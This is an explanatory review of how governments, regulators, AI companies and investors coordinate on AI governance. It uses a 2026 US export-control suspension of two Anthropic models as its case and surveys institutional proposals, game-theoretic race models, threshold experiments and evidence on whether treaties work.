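# Coordinating AI governance across countries, regulators, companies and investors: what institutional models have and have not achieved

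## Who has to coordinate on AI, and what kinds of institution exist

AI governance is the laws, agreements, technical standards and organisations through which people try to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Much of it is national, but AI products and the money behind them cross borders easily, and nobody has authority over every government, regulator, company and investor whose choices matter. A coordination problem arises when each party's best action depends on what the others do and no one can command them all. For AI, the problem is sharpest with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, because a handful of companies build them and people almost everywhere use them.

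### Two models and the people with a say in them

Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, dealt with most of these parties within a few weeks in 2026. On 28 May, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, helped lead the round, and the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix took part. Fortune (2026) listed among the company's backers sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi, which invest on behalf of their governments. Amazon, another backer, was also Anthropic's main cloud provider and its partner in training models.

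Soon afterwards the company released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By then the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models), private firms and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). On 12 June, days after the launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to either model. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic said the order was so broad that it had to switch both models off for everyone.

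Within two days, officials in Brussels warned that such controls should not be discriminatory, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, then called for cooperation on powerful models and urged Europe to depend less on foreign technology, as reported in Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). By 1 July the US government had lifted the restrictions. Fable 5 became widely available again, but only US organisations with federal approval got Mythos 5 back. Anthropic now said the alarm had begun with a report by security researchers at Amazon, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

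### Three coordination problems

The quarrel between Washington and Brussels is a problem between countries. One government could cut off users everywhere, and the others could do little except object. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) gives two reasons why countries cannot each regulate AI only at home. First, AI products can be used across borders, and misuse and accidents have effects across borders too, so a country with excellent rules is still exposed to what others build. Second, the geopolitical rewards of being ahead make every government reluctant to hold its own companies back. This makes Virkkunen's two requests hard to reconcile. If Europe responds to the cut-off by building its own frontier models, more governments will have to agree before any safety rule covers the whole field.

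Regulators can have trouble coordinating even when no governments are in dispute. The US government took part in testing Fable's safeguards before the launch, and its Commerce Department then forced the model off the market. In June, President Trump also signed an executive order under which federal officials could vet advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but ABC News reported that the framework was still unfinished as of 1 July. Across borders, the questions are more practical: whether one country's testers share their results with another's, and whether a regulator accepts a test it did not run. Progress on these questions may be possible even between rivals. In a study of standard-setting, von Ingersleben found that American and Chinese technical experts collaborate readily on technical AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to work together on ethical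 ones.

The last group is developers, policymakers and investors, who struggle to coordinate partly because they disagree about facts. Anthropic said the technique behind the June order essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. The government evidently considered it dangerous enough to justify withdrawing the product. Nothing in the public record suggests that the two sides had agreed beforehand what kind of weakness would warrant that. Amazon was an investor in Anthropic and its chief supplier, yet Amazon's researchers had found the flaw. The order made no exception for investors, so its ban on all foreigners applied to Singaporeans even though Singapore had put state money into Anthropic.

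Companies also have duties that no regulator set with AI in mind. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its sale of shares to the public, gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". The company's directors decide how to strike the balance when a government, a large investor and its users want different things.

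### Seven jobs an institution can do

Governments can coordinate on AI with or without founding a new organisation. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) distinguish five approaches. Governments can regulate at home and rely on the effects abroad, as the United States does with export controls; apply existing international law to AI; adapt existing international bodies to cover AI; found new institutions modelled on earlier ones; or create a type of institution that has no precedent. Most of the review concerns new institutions modelled on earlier ones. Maas and Villalobos warn that people who propose them tend to underestimate how much harder it has become to found an international organisation since the best-known examples were created.

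They sort the proposals into seven functions, or jobs a body would do. They base these functions on 35 commonly cited examples, 24 neglected ones and 49 proposals for AI.

| Function | What such a body does | Familiar example | A proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Assesses the evidence so that governments argue from the same facts | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | An intergovernmental panel on AI, which France and Canada envisaged in 2018 |
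| Political consensus | Gives states a place to bargain and to set informal norms | G7, a club of rich democracies | A forum hosted by a neutral country |
| Policy coordination | Aligns national rules and helps states apply them | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | A body that certifies countries' oversight of AI |
| Enforcement | Polices bans, licences or limits, usually by monitoring | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | An authority that inspects the most powerful systems |
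| Emergency response | Looks for weak points, gives warning and organises the reaction | Financial Stability Board | A "Geotechnology Stability Board" |
| Joint research | Pools money and scientists | CERN, the European physics laboratory | A single secure facility for advanced AI, with a moratorium on large projects elsewhere |
| Benefit sharing | Gets a technology to people who would otherwise go without | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | A fund that buys or builds AI systems for poorer countries |

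One organisation can do several of these jobs. The IAEA appears in the review as a regulator, an inspector and, through its bank of nuclear fuel, a distributor of benefits. But the jobs can conflict. Distributing access to a powerful technology also spreads its dangers, which an enforcement body exists to prevent. A forum for political consensus faces a trade-off over membership. Including every country slows agreement and may limit it to what the least willing member will accept, but countries left out of a like-minded group (in AI, the argument is usually about China) have no reason to follow what it agrees.

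Ho and colleagues offer a shorter list of four possible bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would combine policy coordination with enforcement by setting standards, helping countries apply them and perhaps monitoring compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology, and an AI Safety Project would bring researchers together with the computing power and models they need. The list has no separate forum for political bargaining and no emergency service. Unlike the longer list, it comes with a chart matching functions to objectives. For harmonising regulation, the chart marks setting standards and helping countries implement them as relevant. For managing geopolitical rivalry, it instead marks monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. On this view, an institution that serves regulators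 well may do little about rivalry between their governments.

### Binding and non-binding agreements, and delegation

A treaty binds the states that ratify it but usually doesn't bind companies directly, so each government has to turn its obligations into domestic law before developers have to comply. Non-binding agreements, which lawyers often call soft law, include summit declarations, statements of principle and codes of conduct. A voluntary commitment is a public promise, by a company or a government, that no law enforces.

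Whether a commitment is legally binding predicts behaviour less well than one might expect. Maas and Villalobos survey research on states that comply with a treaty's letter while evading its purpose, and on non-binding norms that do change conduct. They also describe a trend in US policy towards non-binding agreements in place of treaties. A government request can be hard to distinguish from an order. In late June 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the Trump administration's request. Two weeks earlier, a Commerce Department order had shown what the department could do to a company, so whether OpenAI acted voluntarily is partly a matter of judgement.

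Separately, states choose how much work to delegate to an agency. When they delegate, they give a standing body a defined task, such as collecting data, drafting standards, inspecting sites or settling disputes, and let it work within limits they set. Formal organisations like the World Trade Organization have a founding document and a permanent staff. Some binding treaties have only a small secretariat, such as the "implementation support unit" for the ban on biological weapons. The G7 and G20 are looser groups of governments that have delegated very little. States can also delegate without binding rules. For example, the Codex Alimentarius Commission maintains food standards that countries recognise although no one can enforce them.

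Robert Trager and colleagues propose that each country set up its own regulator to inspect AI companies, while an international organisation certifies the country. Countries would face trade barriers if they lacked a certificate or if their supply chains included AI from uncertified places. States might find this easier to accept than foreign inspectors, since fewer outsiders would see their companies' secrets. However, everyone else would have to trust the national regulator, or at least the organisation that vouches for it.

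### Overlapping institutions

Any new body would join many existing ones. By 2023, AI already had a regime complex, which is a set of overlapping institutions on one subject with no single body above them. That year, Ho and colleagues listed work on AI by the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), the Global Partnership on AI, the G7 and the UN's telecommunication agency. They also listed two international standards organisations, several private initiatives, a European law and a European convention then in preparation, and export controls on chips by the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. They still found little implementation support, oversight or certification.

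Overlap between institutions can be useful, because talks that stall in one place may move in another, and a small club can try out a rule before a large organisation adopts it. But overlap also lets a government that dislikes one body's answer take the question elsewhere or start a rival body. The result can be confusion. In climate policy, for example, the UN climate convention and the UN's shipping agency have both dealt with emissions from ships without agreeing on a solution. Some proposals for AI would keep the overlapping institutions and have one organisation coordinate the others, which assumes that the others will cooperate.

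### How to tell whether an institution works

Researchers who study the effects of institutions commonly distinguish between output, outcome and impact. Output is what an institution produces, such as a treaty text, a standard or an inspection report. Outcome is the change in behaviour that results, and impact is whether the problem itself shrinks. A body that sets standards for testing AI models might produce long documents and hold well-attended meetings without any outcome, because companies go on testing as before. Even if companies changed their testing completely, the standards would have little impact if the new tests missed the dangers that matter.

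The June order illustrates the distinction, although it came from a single government rather than an international body. The output was a directive, and the outcome was the immediate and complete shutdown of a product that Anthropic said was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The impact is disputed. If other public models could find the same software flaws, as the company maintained, then attackers lost little. But Anthropic was not a neutral judge, and officials had been worried about Mythos in particular because the company had warned earlier in the year about the model's ability to find software flaws that hackers could exploit.

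Every claim of success also requires a comparison with what would have happened without the institution, which nobody can observe. A company that already tests its models to protect its reputation may later sign a pledge to test them, and observers may then credit the pledge for the testing. Treaties present the same problem, called selection effects, because governments tend to join agreements they already meant to keep. Observers can also underestimate an institution's effect. Maas and Villalobos point to the argument that counting compliance understates the effect of international rules, since states take a rule into account when they bargain, even while they are trying to bend it.

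### What each kind of evidence can offer

No one kind of evidence settles these questions. Formal models start from assumptions about what each party wants and knows, and derive what it would do. They are good at showing which assumption a conclusion depends on, but they don't show whether that assumption holds for real governments. Laboratory experiments put people in a simplified version of the same situation and change one condition at a time, so they can isolate a cause. But their subjects usually play for small sums and do not answer to a parliament or a board.

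Statistical studies of treaties can estimate an average effect across far more cases than anyone could study closely, but they lose detail and are subject to self-selection. Case histories cover fewer cases in more detail. A historian can follow a decision from one meeting to the next and see why a government gave way. For example, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined American cooperation on nuclear safety with Russia and China and found that more complex technologies required more trust between the two sides, because explaining them meant exposing sensitive information.

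Researchers have long disputed whether such histories apply to AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. Critics of the comparison note that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapon, that it is digital and hard to detect, that companies and other non-state actors do much of the research, and that experts disagree about the risks. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that much of the comparison's value doesn't depend on the two technologies being alike, because it also provides concepts for describing rivalry, makes ambitious proposals discussable, and offers warnings. One such warning is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. On one reading, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a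 way to cement American dominance, and rivals might see an AI plan that locked in one country's lead the same way. Cases used like this can show how an arrangement might fail, but not how likely a similar one for AI would be to succeed.

The record of AI itself, meaning company promises, talks between governments and incidents like the one in June, applies directly, without analogy. However, it is short, and interested parties wrote much of it. Financial evidence, such as share prices and the terms of investment deals, shows what people do with their money, which is often more telling than what they announce, but prices move for many reasons at once. Surveys and interviews record what people in government, technology and finance believe and what they expect of one another. In exercises, they act out a crisis, but they know it will be over by the end of the day.

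## What game theory and laboratory experiments predict

Whether two governments keep an agreement on AI depends partly on what each would gain by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, represents these incentives by assigning each party a payoff for every combination of choices. The payoffs in the two examples below are arbitrary, but their order reflects a real difference between kinds of agreement.

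### Choosing a standard and keeping a limit

Suppose American and European regulators want to exchange reports of AI incidents, and each side has drafted its own format. The reports are useful only if the formats match. In each cell of the table, the first number is the American payoff and the second is the European one.

| | Europe uses the US format | Europe uses the EU format |
|---|---|---|
| **US uses the US format** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
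| **US uses the EU format** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

When two sides use different formats, each would prefer the other to adapt, and they may argue about it for years. Once both use the same format, neither gains by switching, so nobody has to police the agreement. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, an outcome in which no party can do better by changing its own choice alone. Either shared format is an equilibrium, and the difficulty is settling on one.

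A shared limit on training is harder to sustain. If two governments agree to cap the computing power their companies use to train any one model, each would do best by breaking the cap while the other complies. This is true even though both prefer mutual compliance to having neither comply.

| | B keeps the limit | B exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A exceeds it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

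This is the prisoner's dilemma. If B complies with the limit, A gets 5 by exceeding it and 3 by complying. If B exceeds the limit, A gets 1 by exceeding it too and 0 by complying. B faces the same choice, so both exceed the limit and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both complied.

Duncan Snidal's *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) criticized scholars for treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation. It distinguished the dilemma from coordination problems, much as Arthur Stein had done three years earlier. In reply, James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) argued that most negotiations involve both problems, because states must first agree on a deal and then enforce it. When states care more about the future, cheating is easier to deter, but they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, since they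 will live with those terms for longer. Talks on limiting AI training could therefore fail over where to set the limit, before enforcement became an issue.

### How soon cheating must come to light

If the two governments play the training game only once, both exceed the limit. In reality they deal with each other repeatedly, and each can threaten to abandon the limit if the other breaks it. The threat depends on noticing the breach. Suppose a government can cheat for k periods before the other finds out, after which both ignore the limit for good. The calculation needs four more symbols:

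- T (temptation) is what a government gets per period by cheating while the other complies, which is 5 in the table.
- R (reward) is what each gets when both comply, which is 3.
- P (punishment) is what each gets when neither complies, which is 1.
- δ, the discount factor, is the value today of one unit of payoff that arrives a period from now. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is lower if a government is impatient or doubts that the arrangement will last.

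Complying for ever is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A cheater gets T for k periods and P from then on, which is worth

T(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) + δ^k P/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both values by (1 − δ) shows that complying is at least as good as cheating when R ≥ T(1 − δ^k) + δ^k P. Rearranged, the condition is

**δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).**

The right-hand side compares what a cheater gains each period before discovery (T − R) with how far its payoff falls afterwards (T − P). The left-hand side shrinks as the delay grows, because a later punishment matters less.

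With the payoffs in the table, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If δ is 0.9, then δ^6 is about 0.53 and δ^7 about 0.48, so cooperation survives a delay of up to six periods in detecting cheating. If the temptation T rises from 5 to 9 and nothing else changes, the right-hand side becomes 6/8, or 0.75. Since 0.9² is 0.81 and 0.9³ is about 0.73, cooperation then survives a delay of only two periods. If T goes above 21, cooperation fails even with a delay of one period.

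Larger gains from cheating therefore require faster detection. More patient parties can tolerate slower detection, and with δ at 0.95 the two limits rise to thirteen periods and five. But a cap on AI training would be hardest to sustain when breaking it promised the greatest advantage, and an inspectorate that was fast enough in quiet years might then be too slow. Inspectors can at least work to explicit deadlines, as the IAEA does with its detection goals for nuclear material.

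The formula optimistically assumes that punishment returns the cheater to P, the payoff from an equal race. If a few months of secret training gave a lasting lead, the cheater would stay ahead even after everyone else had abandoned the limit. The threat to end the agreement for good may also be hard to believe, because carrying it out would hurt the injured party too, giving it reason to negotiate a new agreement.

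### Secret leads and slow news

Two recent models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh deal with the lasting lead directly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop their technology, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, it creates a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and this risk can grow as the gap widens. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

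Fudenberg and Koh use "pacing" to mean that firms keep level with safety research. If the danger is low, the firms race and cannot sustain an agreement to pace. If the danger is high enough and each firm can see the other's progress, constant racing is not an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between these two levels of danger, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The lower boundary is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper is (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α measures how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β measures how strongly a rival's progress reduces them.

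In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The danger is 0.9, close to the level at which constant racing would stop being an equilibrium. Even so, a leader that slows down until a determined rival catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the leader racing. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone.

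Fudenberg and Koh then let firms develop new capabilities in secret, so rivals see them only after a lag, when they reach the market. A firm that races during this lag gains a lead before anyone can respond, and keeps it. At intermediate danger, pacing is possible only if the lag is below a critical length, much as in the repeated game. At low danger, pacing is impossible however short the lag. At high danger, pacing is possible with any lag, but so is racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies, such as the testing organisation METR, could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release.

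In their other model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each of two firms learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped developing the technology. Stopping is permanent, and the risk comes only from pushing the technology further. The firm that stops first falls further behind, and the risk continues, until its rival hears the news and stops too. In the main numerical example, if the news takes more than 15 periods on average to arrive, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes.

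When firms distrust each other, a modest improvement in monitoring could make things worse. Suppose each thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is the kind of firm that would ever stop. With the other numbers unchanged, they can still agree to stop on the same day if news takes more than about 2.3 periods on average to arrive. If news arrives sooner, each prefers to continue until it sees the other stop, and the agreement collapses. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about 0.56 of a period. The exact figures depend on parameters that nobody has measured for real AI companies.

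### When knowing a rival's strength is dangerous

Monitoring might also reveal how capable a rival is, and knowing this affects a race differently from knowing whether the rival is complying. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because safety slows it down, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

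Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster. The formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when μ is 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
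| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and in these examples so does having fewer teams. Surprisingly, information about capability makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety. When everyone's capability is public, the leader knows its margin over the second team and chooses a safety level equal to that margin divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a margin of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

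Even within this model, publishing every team's capability is sometimes safer than letting each team know only its own. With two teams, and enmity and μ both at 0.5, the risk is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when they are private. A more basic problem is that the model assumes the highest score always wins, however small the margin.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed that assumption by letting luck affect who wins. Their parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead improves the chance of winning. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss, and when it is infinite, the better performer always wins, as in the earlier model. With their illustrative values, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 gives a state roughly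 a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives it 95%. In less decisive races, public information reduces danger on balance, because states that learn they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the added danger when they learn they are close.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with cold-war history. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and it set off a race. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because they were chosen as illustrations.

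An inspectorate could use this result by confirming that each company is within an agreed limit without publishing how close each is to the frontier. Whether AI is a decisive race depends on whether a small lead in capability reliably turns into victory. The model does not establish this, and experts disagree about it.

### Disagreement about the payoffs

Much of the recent argument about AI races is about which payoffs the models should assume. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which competitors race no matter how large the shared catastrophe might be. The reasoning is that if a rival will deploy a dangerous system anyway, and the disaster would hit everyone, a party that holds back avoids little harm and gives up the prize.

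*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work, face a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that supporters of racing may overestimate what the winner would gain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The disagreement over racing is about how much of the gain a winner would survive to enjoy and whether one country's restraint changes what the others do.

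The answer also depends on who bears the risk. In an older model, *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who skip safety procedures move faster, but any setback affects only them. A regulator might therefore let some of them take that risk. In the shared-disaster models, a disaster harms careful firms as well as careless ones.

Models can also suggest bargains that negotiators might overlook. In *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, a country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal needs no outside enforcer because each country does better by keeping it. But when the rewards of being first are high, the deal works only if the gap between the countries is neither too large nor too small.

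The players in these models each have clear goals and act as a single decision-maker. Real governments often don't, as Washington's handling of Fable 5 suggests. A model can show that pacing is possible if detection is quick and both sides fear a disaster enough, but not that a president, a commerce department and a legislature will all share that fear at the same time.

### Matching the institution to the problem

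If cooperation fails for different reasons, different institutions should be able to help. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) turned this idea into a research programme. It describes an institution by five features: who may join, which issues it covers, how centralised it is, how members control its decisions, and how flexible its rules are. It then tries to explain these features by four aspects of the cooperation problem: disagreement over who gets what, the number of parties, the temptation to cheat, and uncertainty.

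They conjecture that a strong temptation to cheat should lead to more centralised monitoring and to restricted membership, which keeps outsiders who would not contribute from sharing the benefits. Disputes over who gets what should lead to broader membership and a wider range of issues, which give negotiators more to trade. Uncertainty about how the world works should lead to flexible rules, so that states are not stuck with a deal that turns out badly.

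The incident-report format would then suit an open organisation that needs little policing. A training limit would need central monitoring, a small membership and terms that the parties can revise as they learn more about the danger. But keeping the membership small could conflict with the need to include China.

The theory is also a limited guide to what works. It is meant to explain why states designed their institutions as they did, on the assumption that they acted deliberately and in their own interests, and an institution can fit that explanation perfectly without changing anyone's behaviour.

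### Avoiding a disaster in the laboratory

Experiments replace the ideal players in these models with real people. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten poker chips that cost €0.10 each and up to ten that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding. They were not told that the game represented climate change.

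Without the threshold, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, because a cheap chip costs its buyer €0.10 and returns only €0.05. With the threshold, if the other nine students contribute 15 chips each, the last student can complete the target for €6 and avoid losing €15. Nobody gains by cheating as long as the others do their part, so the group only has to coordinate.

In some groups, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and the students learned where it was only after contributing. Beyond the first 100 chips, each extra expensive chip reduced the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. This made the game a prisoner's dilemma again, because the chip cost a student €1 and was worth about €0.20 to that student but €2 to the group as a whole.

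| What the students did not know | Groups that avoided disaster | Average chips contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the threshold was 150 and the loss €15 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| The size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| The threshold (100 to 200) | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

Of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold, 16 contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding disaster. The other four had at most a 20% chance, and none avoided it. Pledges also became less reliable. When the threshold was known, 98% of students contributed at least what they had pledged, and the two groups that failed each did so because one person broke a pledge. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% contributed less than they had pledged.

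In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg then tested how much uncertainty groups could tolerate. No group succeeded when the threshold lay between 135 and 165, or between 140 and 160. Four groups in ten succeeded when it lay between 145 and 155, according to the summary in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025).

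Those students knew from the start how uncertain the threshold was. Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning could rescue a group that was already struggling, with 240 people playing in groups of six over ten rounds. The threshold was a total of $120 in some groups and a random amount between $0 and $240 in others. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups learned that the threshold was between $108 and $132. This encouraged cooperation and made disaster less likely, though not reliably. A vaguer warning, that it was between $84 and $156, did not have that effect.

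This is discouraging for AI, because nobody can say at what level of capability, or after how much training, a system would become catastrophic, let alone with the precision these groups needed. To make much difference, a scientific panel would have to narrow down where the danger begins. Persuading every government that the worst outcome would be terrible might change little, because uncertainty about the size of the loss did not stop the students from cooperating.

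The comparison has limits because the students played for small sums and had equal resources, whereas AI developers and governments are very unequal and have months to negotiate. Talking may help more in those conditions. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which three rich and three poor players were much more likely to avoid disaster if they could exchange pledges, because the rich could signal that they would make up for the poor players' smaller means. Role-playing exercises with officials include some of the politics that student games leave out.

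More importantly, the students could save money by holding back, but they could not win a market or a military advantage by reaching the threshold first. An AI race adds that temptation, so these games may understate how hard it is to cooperate. They may also overstate the difficulty in one respect, because governments can change the rules and the students could not.

Barrett and Dannenberg recommend that negotiators do so and give two examples. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so joining became worthwhile as long as enough others joined. A treaty on pollution from ships relied on technical standards that became more valuable to each country as more countries adopted them. For a training limit, trade penalties could reduce T, the payoff from cheating, giving inspectors more time to catch it.

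## What statistics on treaties and international organisations show

If penalties make cheating less attractive, treaties with penalties should change behaviour more than treaties without them. Researchers can test this by comparing many countries over many years. The broadest review combining their results found some support for the idea, but little evidence that most kinds of treaty work at all.

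### A review of 224 studies

Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published this review in 2022, after ten years of work. As Hoffman explained for Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for global democracy, the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties quantitatively. All the treaties involved more than two countries, and the team sorted them into six fields: environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance.

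The studies measured things as different as trade flows and child labour. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. Researchers usually treat a value beyond about 2 in either direction as unlikely to be due to chance. A treaty that cut pollution by 6%, with a standard error of 2 percentage points, would score 3, and so would one that cut it by 60%, with a standard error of 20 points. Effect sizes in these units therefore show how clearly the evidence points in one direction, but they don't measure how much pollution or child labour a typical treaty prevents.

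Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, their summary for policymakers, that only the trade and finance treaties had measurable success. In the other five fields, the average effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with an increase in child labour, while the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a trade treaty, was associated with one of the largest reductions. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

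The title of Poirier and Hoffman's summary overstates the evidence. In the text, they say that many treaties either have not worked or have not been studied rigorously enough to show that they do. More than 250,000 treaties exist, and researchers have evaluated only a tiny, unrepresentative fraction of them. The trade result looks more reliable because economists have studied it so heavily. *Does the WTO promote trade?*, a Bank of Spain working paper, combines 2,547 estimates from 71 papers on the World Trade Organization. On average, the estimates show that the organisation increases trade, although the effect varies with the sector and the trading partners' incomes.

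### Penalties, inspections and small clubs

Outside trade and finance, the review found that enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's governing body, were the only feature of a treaty's design that might improve results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the review's published protocol, had already set out comparisons by field and by enforcement, so the team probably didn't find the pattern by trying comparisons until one worked. However, the definition of enforcement seems to have narrowed since the protocol, which gave "naming and shaming" as an example alongside fines and legal penalties.

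This result suggests that inspections alone may not sustain a limit on AI training. In the game theory, quick detection helped only because retaliation followed, which would explain why oversight without penalties had no visible effect. But governments decide which treaties include penalties, and they may accept them mainly where they already intend to comply. The comparison therefore doesn't show what would happen if negotiators added penalties to a treaty whose members had refused them.

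Trade and finance treaties worked with or without written penalties, so the penalties do not explain their success, as Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. Market enforcement, which is pressure from banks, investors or trading partners rather than a court or government, may be one reason they worked. A country that breaks financial rules may find it harder to borrow even if no treaty prescribes a punishment.

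The review also found that treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to have larger effects, perhaps because large groups settle for weaker texts. Agreements made through economic bodies such as the OECD and the WTO did better than those made through UN agencies. But a forum's size is hard to separate from its subject here. The WTO has more than 160 members, so its record is poor evidence that small forums work better and may only be more evidence that trade treaties work.

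Effects were largest when researchers measured them from the signing of a treaty. They were much smaller when measured from ratification, and Hoffman reported none from the treaty's entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the legal obligation does. *Before ratification* offers another explanation. A government that wants a treaty may change its policies early to win over people in a partner country whose support is needed for ratification there. If so, a study that measures effects only from ratification would miss much of what the treaty achieved.

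### Why good compliance can mislead

Political scientists were already arguing about enforcement in the early 1990s, when Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and others pointed out that governments generally comply with treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations. They blamed most breaches on ambiguous wording, weak administrations, or social and economic change. They proposed better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency.

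Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, agreed that compliance was high but doubted that it was good evidence about enforcement. They imagined a school board member who counts mistakes at school concerts and concludes that rehearsals are useless, because orchestras that rehearse less make no more mistakes than the others. She doesn't realise that those orchestras have switched to easier music. Governments also choose what to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect members to break. This selection can make an undemanding treaty look successful.

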